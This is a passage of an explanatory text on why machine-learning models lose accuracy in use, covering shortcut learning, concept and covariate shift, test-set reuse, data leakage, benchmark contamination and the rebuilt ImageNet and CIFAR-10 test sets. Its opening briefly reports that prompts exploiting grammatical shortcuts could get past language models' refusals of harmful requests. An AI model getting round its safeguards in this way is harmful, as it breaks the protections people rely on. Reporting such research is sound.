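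Language models can use the form of a question as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons (2025)* found that they associate grammatical patterns with subject areas and lose accuracy when a familiar pattern appears in a different area. Prompts that exploited this association could also get around a model's refusals of harmful requests. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because it could not confirm that the training data contained the association. It did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

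*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth (2025)* argues that misleading associations in training text also produce confident false statements, which persist as models grow. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs (2026)* still describes shortcut use on benchmarks as well documented, and cites a 2025 result in which language models fell back on learned associations when arithmetic problems used unfamiliar symbols. These studies show that scale and broad pretraining had not eliminated shortcuts by 2025. They do not establish how often the newest models use shortcuts in ordinary work, partly because such tests select cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

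### When the labels themselves change

Shortcuts do not explain every drop in accuracy. If a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, a doctor who still applies the old one will disagree with the new labels as often as a model trained on it, though neither has relied on a misleading feature. Accuracy can also drop because the inputs become harder. A pedestrian on an unlit road is difficult for people to see too.

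Defenders of the shortcut account can reply that many apparent changes in the labels come from missing inputs. Suppose that a certain faint shadow on an X-ray indicates pneumonia in 80% of patients with a fever and 10% of patients without one. At one hospital, 70% of the patients with this shadow have a fever, and at another only 20% do. For a model that sees only the X-ray, the probability of pneumonia is

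0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59% at one hospital

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% at the other

The best answer for the same image changes from "pneumonia" at one hospital to "no pneumonia" at the other, so this is concept shift. If the model also receives the patient's temperature, the shift becomes covariate shift, because the relation between inputs and label is then the same at both hospitals and only the mix of patients differs.

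Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their pneumonia networks received only the X-ray, whereas doctors also use the patient's history and symptoms to make a diagnosis. Missing inputs can also make a model more likely to rely on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that is not in the photograph, which the model could get only through the ink. If so, the most accurate model on the source data would have had to use the ink, even though the marks would be absent in use.

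A change of definition can be treated as a missing input by adding the date or the hospital's name to the data, but this helps only if the source data include examples labelled under both definitions. At Mount Sinai, a case was labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. A model trained on data from several hospitals could learn such differences if the data identified the hospital for each image, but no model could learn a standard that a hospital adopts after training. Identifying the hospital would also give the model the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found.

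For other drops, the two accounts are compatible. The marker model loses 45 points at the new hospital because technicians there place markers differently and because the model relies on markers. The loss requires both conditions, so there is no correct way to divide the 45 points between them.

The accounts differ only on whether a better model was available. The term β from the previous section, the combined source and target error of the best joint model, captures this difference. In the marker example, β is at most 20%, because the lung model is wrong on 10% of cases at each hospital. Developers could have avoided the loss with the same inputs by training on X-rays where the marker and the diagnosis were unrelated. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, no choice of features would have helped.

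## The test score was too high to begin with

Accuracy can also drop in use without any distribution shift, if the test score overstated the model's accuracy on the source data. Suppose a model scored 84% on its test set but is right in only 80% of all cases like those it was tested on. Its users will see accuracy drop by four points even if their cases come from the same distribution. Chance can cause an error of this size on a small test set, but it makes scores too low as often as too high. Picking the model with the best test score out of many, or letting information about the test answers into training, tends to make scores too high.

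### Picking the best of many models

Suppose a team trains several models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same examples. With 1,000 examples, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The team reports only the highest score. If the scores vary independently, the expected results are:

| Models tested | Best score, 1,000 examples | Best score, 10,000 examples |
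|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% |

The model with the highest test score is no better than the others, and its expected accuracy on new examples is still 80%. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) argues that there is little cause for concern when developers settle on all their models before testing any of them, because test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 examples.

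Models' scores are usually correlated, because similar models tend to get the same examples wrong. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 100 models scores on average 1.6 points too high on 1,000 examples, rather than 3.2.

Outsiders can rarely make this correction, because they don't know how many models a developer tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. They calculate that 27 related versions require the same margin of safety as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how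 closely the scores are correlated. Many published differences are too small to be conclusive even without this correction. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, Yang and Chen found that the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better.

### Test-set reuse on Kaggle

Developers usually see one model's score before they design the next, which makes the worst-case error much larger. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined how much harm this does in practice, using data from 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where contestants compete to build the most accurate model.

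Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which part each belongs to. Until the competition ends, they see only their scores on the public part, so they can tune their models to that part but not to the private one. Both parts come from the same source, which rules out distribution shift. Public accuracy minus private accuracy is therefore an estimate of the adaptivity gap.

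Of the 120 competitions, 34 used accuracy as the measure. In 29 of these, the average gap was between −2 and +2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. The other five had larger gaps, but also flaws in their design. One did not split its data randomly, three had a public or private part of only about 90 to 210 examples, and one took all its test data from seven people.

Overfitting should be worst among the leading entries, which contestants had probably tuned most. Roelofs and colleagues looked at the top 10% of entries in the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, one of which had received more than 35,000. Public and private scores matched closely in two of the competitions. They differed by about one point in the other two, but in one of these the private score was higher.

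Tuning may still have had an effect. Large gaps occurred more often than a simple model of chance predicts, especially among the top entries, although this could also be because entries were built with the same software. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse. Smaller projects may be at greater risk. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automated searches for a model's best settings and found this kind of overfitting in about 40% of runs.

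Researchers are still studying why reusing a test set does so much less harm than the worst case allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses Arora and Zhang's proposal to measure how many bits it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If b bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2^b that the developers could have listed in advance. The error in the test score then grows in proportion to √(b/n), however often they looked at the scores. A model built from standard parts with a few adjusted settings has a short description, so it cannot contain much information about particular test examples.

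### Leakage

Unlike Kaggle contestants, who never see the test labels, scientists who build and test their own models usually have the whole dataset, so information from the test examples can easily get into training. Suppose researchers have data on 10,000 genes from 50 patients. Some genes will match the diagnosis by chance. If the researchers use all 50 patients to pick the best-matching genes and only then set ten patients aside for testing, the chance matches will also hold for those ten. The model will score well on those ten patients and fail on new ones.

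Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, classify this as one of eight types of leakage. Another type is using an input that gives away the answer, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Antibiotic orders probably raised the Epic sepsis model's measured performance in a similar way. The classification also covers test sets that do not represent the population of interest, which other researchers would call distribution shift. Kapoor and Narayanan include the pneumonia networks that did worse at a new hospital as an example.

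Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. The latest count, published in May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is 648 papers from 30 fields. In the reviews listed there, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to 17 of 17 in a review of satellite imaging. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that the total is a vast underestimate, because reviewers tend to find leakage in most of the papers they check. However, researchers may be more likely to review fields where they already suspect problems, and the count does not measure how much leakage inflated each paper's results.

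Kapoor and Narayanan measured that effect in one field by re-analysing research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that had used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage only in those four. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, by Wang, the advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

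Wang had incorrectly reused a dataset in which someone had already filled in the missing values. Filled-in values can leak information if they were estimated using the test cases. If the outcome was also used to estimate them, a filled-in poverty rate can contain information about whether a war broke out.

### Contamination of training text

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions and their answers also appear. If a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test questions and gets 80% of the others right, it will score 84%.

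One way to detect this is to write new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 problems with similar numbers of steps and similar answers, and kept the problems private. Other people who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under time pressure solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Two language models from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

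Despite this matching, some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. By chance alone, the two scores of a model with 85% accuracy would usually differ by no more than three points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

Memorisation explains only part of the pattern. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k questions tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained models on similar problems, or used GSM8k scores to choose which version to release.

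Leaking information on purpose gives a cleaner measure of its effect. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to the right one. He trained two copies of a model, giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that only one copy had seen each answer. He repeated this for two models and two programming languages. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by nearly as much when he reworded the tasks. These figures do not estimate the effect of ordinary contamination, because he repeated each record 32 times in training.

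Developers try to remove test questions from training text by searching for matching strings of words, but this misses reworded versions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems in a harder set from CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

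They then trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. When these made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In their experiments, such gains mostly did not extend to similar benchmarks, although the comparison tests were imperfect. They had found no equivalents of MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data, so these figures show a possible effect of contamination, not how much it has inflated actual MuSR scores.

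Contamination may matter less to people who only want to know which model is better. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 older public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.997). Their method detected most of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the original questions, but it missed those trained on reworded ones. A second comparison, with newly written questions, gave a correlation of 0.972. However, rankings don't show inflation that all models share. If contamination adds ten points to every score, the order stays the same, but every model will still make more errors in use than its score suggests.

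### Errors in both directions on SWE-bench Verified

A test score can also be too low. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model must write a fix for each one that passes automatic tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by removing faulty problems from an older benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

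They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test, for example, required a function name that was not in the problem description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. These percentages apply only to problems that a model had trouble with, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If solving those required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

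The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, which is evidence that they had seen those problems in training. OpenAI gave examples rather than a rate, so the audit does not show how many points this contamination added to any model's score.

The two faults do not simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the original fix may know the function name that a faulty test requires, while the same test rejects a correct solution from a model that has never seen the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention. As more models learn such details, scores may rise even if the models do not get better at programming.

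OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The pass rate of leading models on that benchmark's public problems has also climbed quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro too.

### Checking with new data from the same source

Developers can distinguish an inflated score from distribution shift by testing the finished model once on new data from the original source. Suppose the model scored 84% on the old test set and is 80% accurate in use. If it also scores 80% on the new data, the original score was too high. If it scores 84%, the drop comes from differences between the source and target data, including any that made shortcuts stop working. A score of 82% would suggest that each cause accounts for about half of the drop. The new test set has to be large enough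 that chance alone is unlikely to produce differences of this size.

The main difficulty is getting data from the same source. Kaggle does this by randomly splitting one test set, but researchers who build a new test set years later may introduce a distribution shift, as Roelofs and colleagues point out about the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

Testing on new data also misses some faults. Fresh questions in the style of MuSR would not have exposed the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues produced, because the gains extended to questions the models had never seen. Similarly, new patient records would not expose a model that predicts high blood pressure from the drugs that treat it, if the new records also list those drugs. To detect that kind of leakage, developers have to test the model with only the information that would be available when someone needs the prediction.

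## How much of the gap each cause explains

Changed data, shortcuts and an inflated test score can all contribute to the same drop in accuracy. Researchers can narrow down the causes by comparing many models, or many kinds of input, on the same two sets of data.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Researchers had been tuning models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the two test sets. If reusing a test set does serious harm, these were likely places to find it.

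The team repeated the original steps for collecting and labelling pictures. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection as the old ones, and two graduate students on the team labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using only photographs from about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw 48 pictures at a time and selected those that belonged to a given class.

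At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly the picture shows its class. The workers also judged pictures from the original test set without knowing which they were. The team could then choose 10,000 new pictures with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the originals.

Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models' ranking barely changed.

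| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model of the time | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model of the time | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

On both test sets, a straight line describes the relation between the two scores well:

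CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

### Slopes above one

The slope of each line is the number of points models gained on the new pictures for every point they gained on the old ones. Suppose researchers raise the original score from 70% to 80%, and half of this gain comes from fitting the particular test examples. That half would not carry over to new pictures, so the new score would rise by only five points and the slope would be 0.5. Heavy tuning to the original test set should therefore produce a slope below one.

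Both slopes were above one, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. By the ImageNet formula, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% on the old pictures goes with a rise from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the adaptivity gap, the optimism that comes from tuning on the test set, was unlikely to explain the drops. They acknowledged an exception, since tuning that inflated every model's score by the same three points would have lowered the line without changing its slope.

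A slope above one can also arise simply because the new pictures are harder. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every picture has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts 0 to 50%, 1 to 84% and 2 to 98%. When the average difficulty rises, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so accuracy falls less for a classifier that was close to 100%.

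The CIFAR-10 results fit the formula closely. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which is a fall from 2.14 to 1.70 on the scale inside Φ. The older method's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, or from 1.06 to 0.62 on that scale. Both falls are just under 0.45, so the same increase in difficulty would lower the best model's accuracy by 2.9 points and the older method's by 12.5. The slope of 1.69 is therefore poor evidence that newer models had become more robust. It is still evidence against heavy tuning, because the best models did not lose more accuracy than this increase in difficulty would produce. Recht and colleagues offered the formula only as a plausible illustration.

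Two further ImageNet test sets gave more direct evidence of a distribution gap. The team drew them from the same Flickr candidates, checked the labels by hand, and changed only the rule for choosing pictures.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the originals | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
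| Highest selection frequencies in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the best and worst deep networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and its closest equivalents. But it did not explain the original drop. The average selection frequency was 71% for the original pictures and 73% for the matched set. If selection frequency measures how easy a picture is, models should have done slightly better on the matched set than on the originals.

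### Noisy votes

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the reason was the small number of votes per picture. Ten workers' votes give only a noisy estimate of the share of people who would select a picture, and the noise affects old and new pictures differently.

Suppose, to invent an example, that workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and ambiguous ones 60% of the time. In the original test set, 80% of pictures are clear, because its creators had already filtered them. In the unfiltered Flickr pool, only 20% are clear. A clear picture receives exactly eight votes out of ten with a probability of 19.4%, and an ambiguous one with a probability of 12.1%. The share of clear pictures among those with eight votes is then

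0.8 × 19.4% / (0.8 × 19.4% + 0.2 × 12.1%) = 87% in the original test set

0.2 × 19.4% / (0.2 × 19.4% + 0.8 × 12.1%) = 29% in the Flickr pool

Matching each original picture with a Flickr picture that has the same number of votes produces a test set with far more ambiguous pictures, even though the votes are unbiased.

More votes reduce the problem but do not remove it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, matching on n votes per picture produces a test set that mixes the intended distribution with the unfiltered pool. The intended distribution's share is n / (n + α + β), where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. If α and β are both 2, this share is 71% with ten votes and 91% with 40.

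Engstrom and colleagues then had about 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new pictures, so the new pictures, which had earlier been two points higher, were now 4.5 points lower. Both averages were higher than before, probably because they accepted only workers with good records. The change of workers does not explain the whole effect, because the first team's votes also showed signs of it. Matching on five of those votes per picture instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were the cause.

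Engstrom and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by giving more weight to the kinds of new picture that were too rare. Matching on the 40 new votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so they also tried two statistical corrections. The first, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one vote at a time, gave a drop of 4.6 points. The second, which fits a model of the true selection frequencies, gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the original 11.7 points.

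### A shift that the researchers had not intended

This correction shows that ImageNet accuracy did not fall by almost 12 points on pictures just as clear as the originals. The new test set contained more ambiguous pictures, on which models do worse, and Engstrom and colleagues estimated that this difference caused about 70% of the drop. The difference is a covariate shift, so the correction does not refute the explanation that the data changed.

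The researchers caused the shift unintentionally when they built the test set, but users may meet a similar one. In use, models classify photographs without ten people first voting on them, so those photographs are likely to include more ambiguous cases than a filtered test set does.

The other 3.6 points may have several causes. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, and the correction does not account for this. Workers' standards may also have changed between the two projects, and only the original pictures had passed both the old and the new standards. The rest could come from other differences between the pictures or from tuning on the test set.

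The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. For ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.13 before the correction and 1.01 after it, with a margin of 0.09, so the slope is no longer clearly above one. A slope of one still gives no sign that later models gained mainly by tuning. Even if tuning caused all of the remaining 3.6 points, it would account for less than a third of the drop. The close match between public and private scores on Kaggle suggests its real share is smaller.

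Shortcuts may help explain why some pictures are harder. Recht and colleagues had people classify the CIFAR-10 pictures that were hardest for models, and average human accuracy was about the same on the old and new pictures. The new pictures therefore seem to have been harder for the models but not for people, although the team considered this only a first step.

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores how strongly each picture contains features that the model associates with other classes, such as a sea background, which is typical of ships. Test sets from new distributions had higher average scores than the original test set, and this shift towards confusing pictures was a major source of the drop in accuracy. A model that mistakes a bird over the sea for a ship has relied on a shortcut, but an increase in such pictures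 in the test set is also a covariate shift.

### Dividing a drop between inputs and labels

The ImageNet correction was possible because the researchers knew which property of the pictures to measure. Cai and colleagues propose a method that does not require such knowledge, but does require labelled examples from both the source and the target. It compares the two on a shared distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) is how often an input x occurs in the source data and q(x) is how often it occurs in the target data, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to

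p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let r(x) be the model's error rate on input x with the source relation between inputs and labels, and r′(x) its error rate with the target relation. The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

1. the average of r over the shared inputs, minus its average over the source inputs (covariate shift towards familiar but harder inputs)
2. the average of r′ − r over the shared inputs (concept shift)
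3. the average of r′ over the target inputs, minus its average over the shared inputs (covariate shift towards inputs that are rare or absent in the source)

The terms always add up to the whole change because each term starts from the average where the previous one ended. In the earlier example with two groups, group A falls from 90% of cases to 50%, and the error rate on group B rises from 30% to 40%. The shared distribution is 79% group A and 21% group B. The three terms are 2.6, 2.1 and 10.3 points, which add up to the total loss of 15. Concept shift is the second term, at 2.1 points, compared with five if the mix of groups changes first and one if the labels change first. Using the shared distribution is a convention for settling the order, and a different shared distribution would give somewhat different shares. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions were not very sensitive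 to this choice.

In practice, nobody knows p(x) or q(x), so developers train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the source or the target. The inputs it classifies with the least confidence are common in both and receive the most weight. If it separates the two sets perfectly, they share no inputs and the method does not work.

For the employment model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, the terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, so concept shift caused about three quarters of the drop. Cai and colleagues had deliberately produced this result by leaving out each person's level of education, which affects employment and is higher on average in Maryland. When they put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. The example shows that the method can detect a known cause, but not how common that cause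 is.

They also tested the method on a known covariate shift by training a model only on people aged 25 or under and applying it to the general population. The third term accounted for 17.2 of the 17.4 points lost. In a milder version, where young people were over-represented in the training data, more of the loss fell under the first term, and reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

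### Shares that depend on the model

The satellite-image example shows that the same change in the data can count as a different type of shift for different models. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use, an ordinary one and one trained by DANN, a method that encourages a network to learn features that look the same in training and target images. The training images dated from before 2013, and the target images dated from 2016 or later and had a different mix of world regions. They applied the decomposition to each network's internal features instead of the raw images.

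| Term | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder inputs common to both | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Concept shift | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Inputs rare in the source | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |

The total drops were almost equal, at 7.4 and 7.0 points, and DANN did no better on the target images. It had made the features from the two periods similar, but the same features now went with different labels in each period. Under the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, β can grow in this way as the divergence shrinks. A statement such as "concept shift caused most of the drop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which inputs or features the analysis used.

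### Census records and traffic data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to real shifts in five tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as census records). They examined 169 pairs of source and target data in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Concept shift was the main cause of the drop in most pairs, though the paper gives the proportion as 80% in one place and 87% in another.

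The table gives seven of their cases. R² measures how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across many models, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Prediction task | Source → target | Drop (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
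| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income (constructed shift) | Mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs are responsible, such as the state of the local economy, which a census record does not describe.

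The proportion of 80% or more is not a reliable estimate for tabular data in general, because the pairs come from only seven settings, most compare places instead of periods, and many share the same source data. Liu and colleagues also tested models across demographic groups, for example by training on white men and testing on non-white women. In the standard datasets for such tests, these models did almost as well as the best model for the target group, so the relation between inputs and labels differed little between groups.

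Liu and colleagues also looked for the people whose labels had changed most. They trained one model on the source and another on the target, both weighted towards the shared inputs, and measured how much the two models' outputs differed for each person. A small decision tree then described where the differences were largest. With California as the source and Puerto Rico as the target, the largest differences were mainly for college-educated people in business and education jobs. Developers could use such a description to decide where to collect new labels. Like an error rule, the description is a readable condition, but learning it requires labelled target data. Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

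*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the same study, reports that training methods meant to withstand distribution shift did no better than ordinary methods. This is unsurprising under concept shift, because the source data may contain little information about how inputs relate to labels in the target data.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight lines for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are examples of a pattern that Miller and colleagues named "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Across many models, higher source accuracy tends to go with higher target accuracy. Where this holds, a developer can expect the model with the best test score to be among the best in use, even if its accuracy drops by ten points.

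Many researchers have also taken the pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. If such shortcuts were common, the models with the best source scores would often have the worst target scores, as the marker model did in the earlier X-ray example.

The pattern is weaker under concept shift, when the same inputs come to have different labels. In Liu and colleagues' data, R² was 0.75 and 0.84 in the two cases where covariate shift dominated, and no higher than 0.51 in the others. The rankings of training methods also varied from one concept shift to another, so knowing the best method for one was little help in choosing a method for the next.

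Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, object that most benchmarks could not have revealed harmful shortcuts. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them. If the target pictures also show cows on grass, the shortcut raises accuracy on both sets and the model stays on the line. To expose the shortcut, the target data need cows on sand or camels on grass.

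*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a benchmark can test reliance on shortcuts only if the misleading association reverses in the target data or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive correlation between source and target accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues found this correlation in most leading benchmarks and concluded that those benchmarks are unsuitable for testing reliance on shortcuts.

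The argument removes a reason to think that shortcuts are rare, but it does not show that they are common, which depends on how often such associations reverse in users' data. If cows nearly always stand on grass in that data too, the benchmark estimates average accuracy reasonably well, and errors on the rare cow on a beach matter only to users who need that case to be right.

Averaging can hide harmful shortcuts even when the target data contain them. Suppose that an association holds in 60% of target pictures and reverses in the other 40%. One model is 80% accurate on the first kind and 50% on the second. Another relies more on the association and is 90% accurate on the first kind and 42% on the second. Their overall accuracies are

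0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 42% = 70.8%

If the second model also has higher source accuracy, the two models are on the line, even though the second does worse on 40% of the target pictures.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches target data for such subsets. The method found them in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the target examples. A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for subsets this large whose examples share a recognisable theme. These results are a reason to check target accuracy by group.

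Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the positive relation between source and target accuracy for the whole target set. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested this on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which colour was a shortcut. Source and target accuracy rose together across models when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The positive relation returned when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels. The same paper found a reversal in satellite images, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) also reports reversals in real data.

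### Which cause dominates in which setting

For ordinary photographs, the best-supported cause is a shift towards harder inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that covariate shift is prevalent in computer vision because human labels are consistent. People label a photograph from what it shows, so the same picture tends to get the same label anywhere. In tabular data, missing variables make concept shift more common, especially between places.

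In medical images pooled from several hospitals, shortcuts can be the largest cause of the gap. Zech and colleagues found that when the two sources had equal pneumonia rates, internal AUC was 0.160 lower and external AUC 0.091 higher than when the rates were most unequal. The shortcut therefore inflated the test result more than it lowered performance at the new hospital, though the second effect is less certain.

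Tuning on the test set seems to be a minor cause when the test set is large and its labels are hidden from developers. Leakage can be the main cause, as it was in the studies of civil war.

No study here divides a single drop in performance among all three causes. The decomposition by Cai and colleagues cannot do so because it has no separate term for shortcuts. Suppose the lungs in an X-ray fully determine the diagnosis. Each image would then have the same label at every hospital, so the method would classify the marker model's entire drop as covariate shift, since healthy lungs with a marker were rare at the first hospital and are common at the second. It would classify the drop the same way for a model that failed because the new images were blurred. To distinguish a shortcut from blurring, researchers have to change the suspected feature and leave the rest of the image alone, as DeGrave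 and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on their COVID-19 X-rays.

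## Language models: where tests and use differ

Unlike the X-ray classifiers, a language model is rarely tested on examples drawn from its training data. Developers train it on much of the public web, then test it on benchmarks written for the purpose. The benchmark questions are not a random sample of the training text or of what users ask, so a model with a high score may still do worse in use, however much text it was trained on.

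### What counts as new data

Language models are trained on much of what people have published, so fewer kinds of input are completely missing from their training data, as group C was in the earlier example. Some inputs are still new, such as a company's private contracts, which were never on the web. The correct answer to a question can also change, as when an election changes who leads a country. This is concept shift. Users also leave out facts that a benchmark question would state, sometimes so many that nobody could answer correctly.

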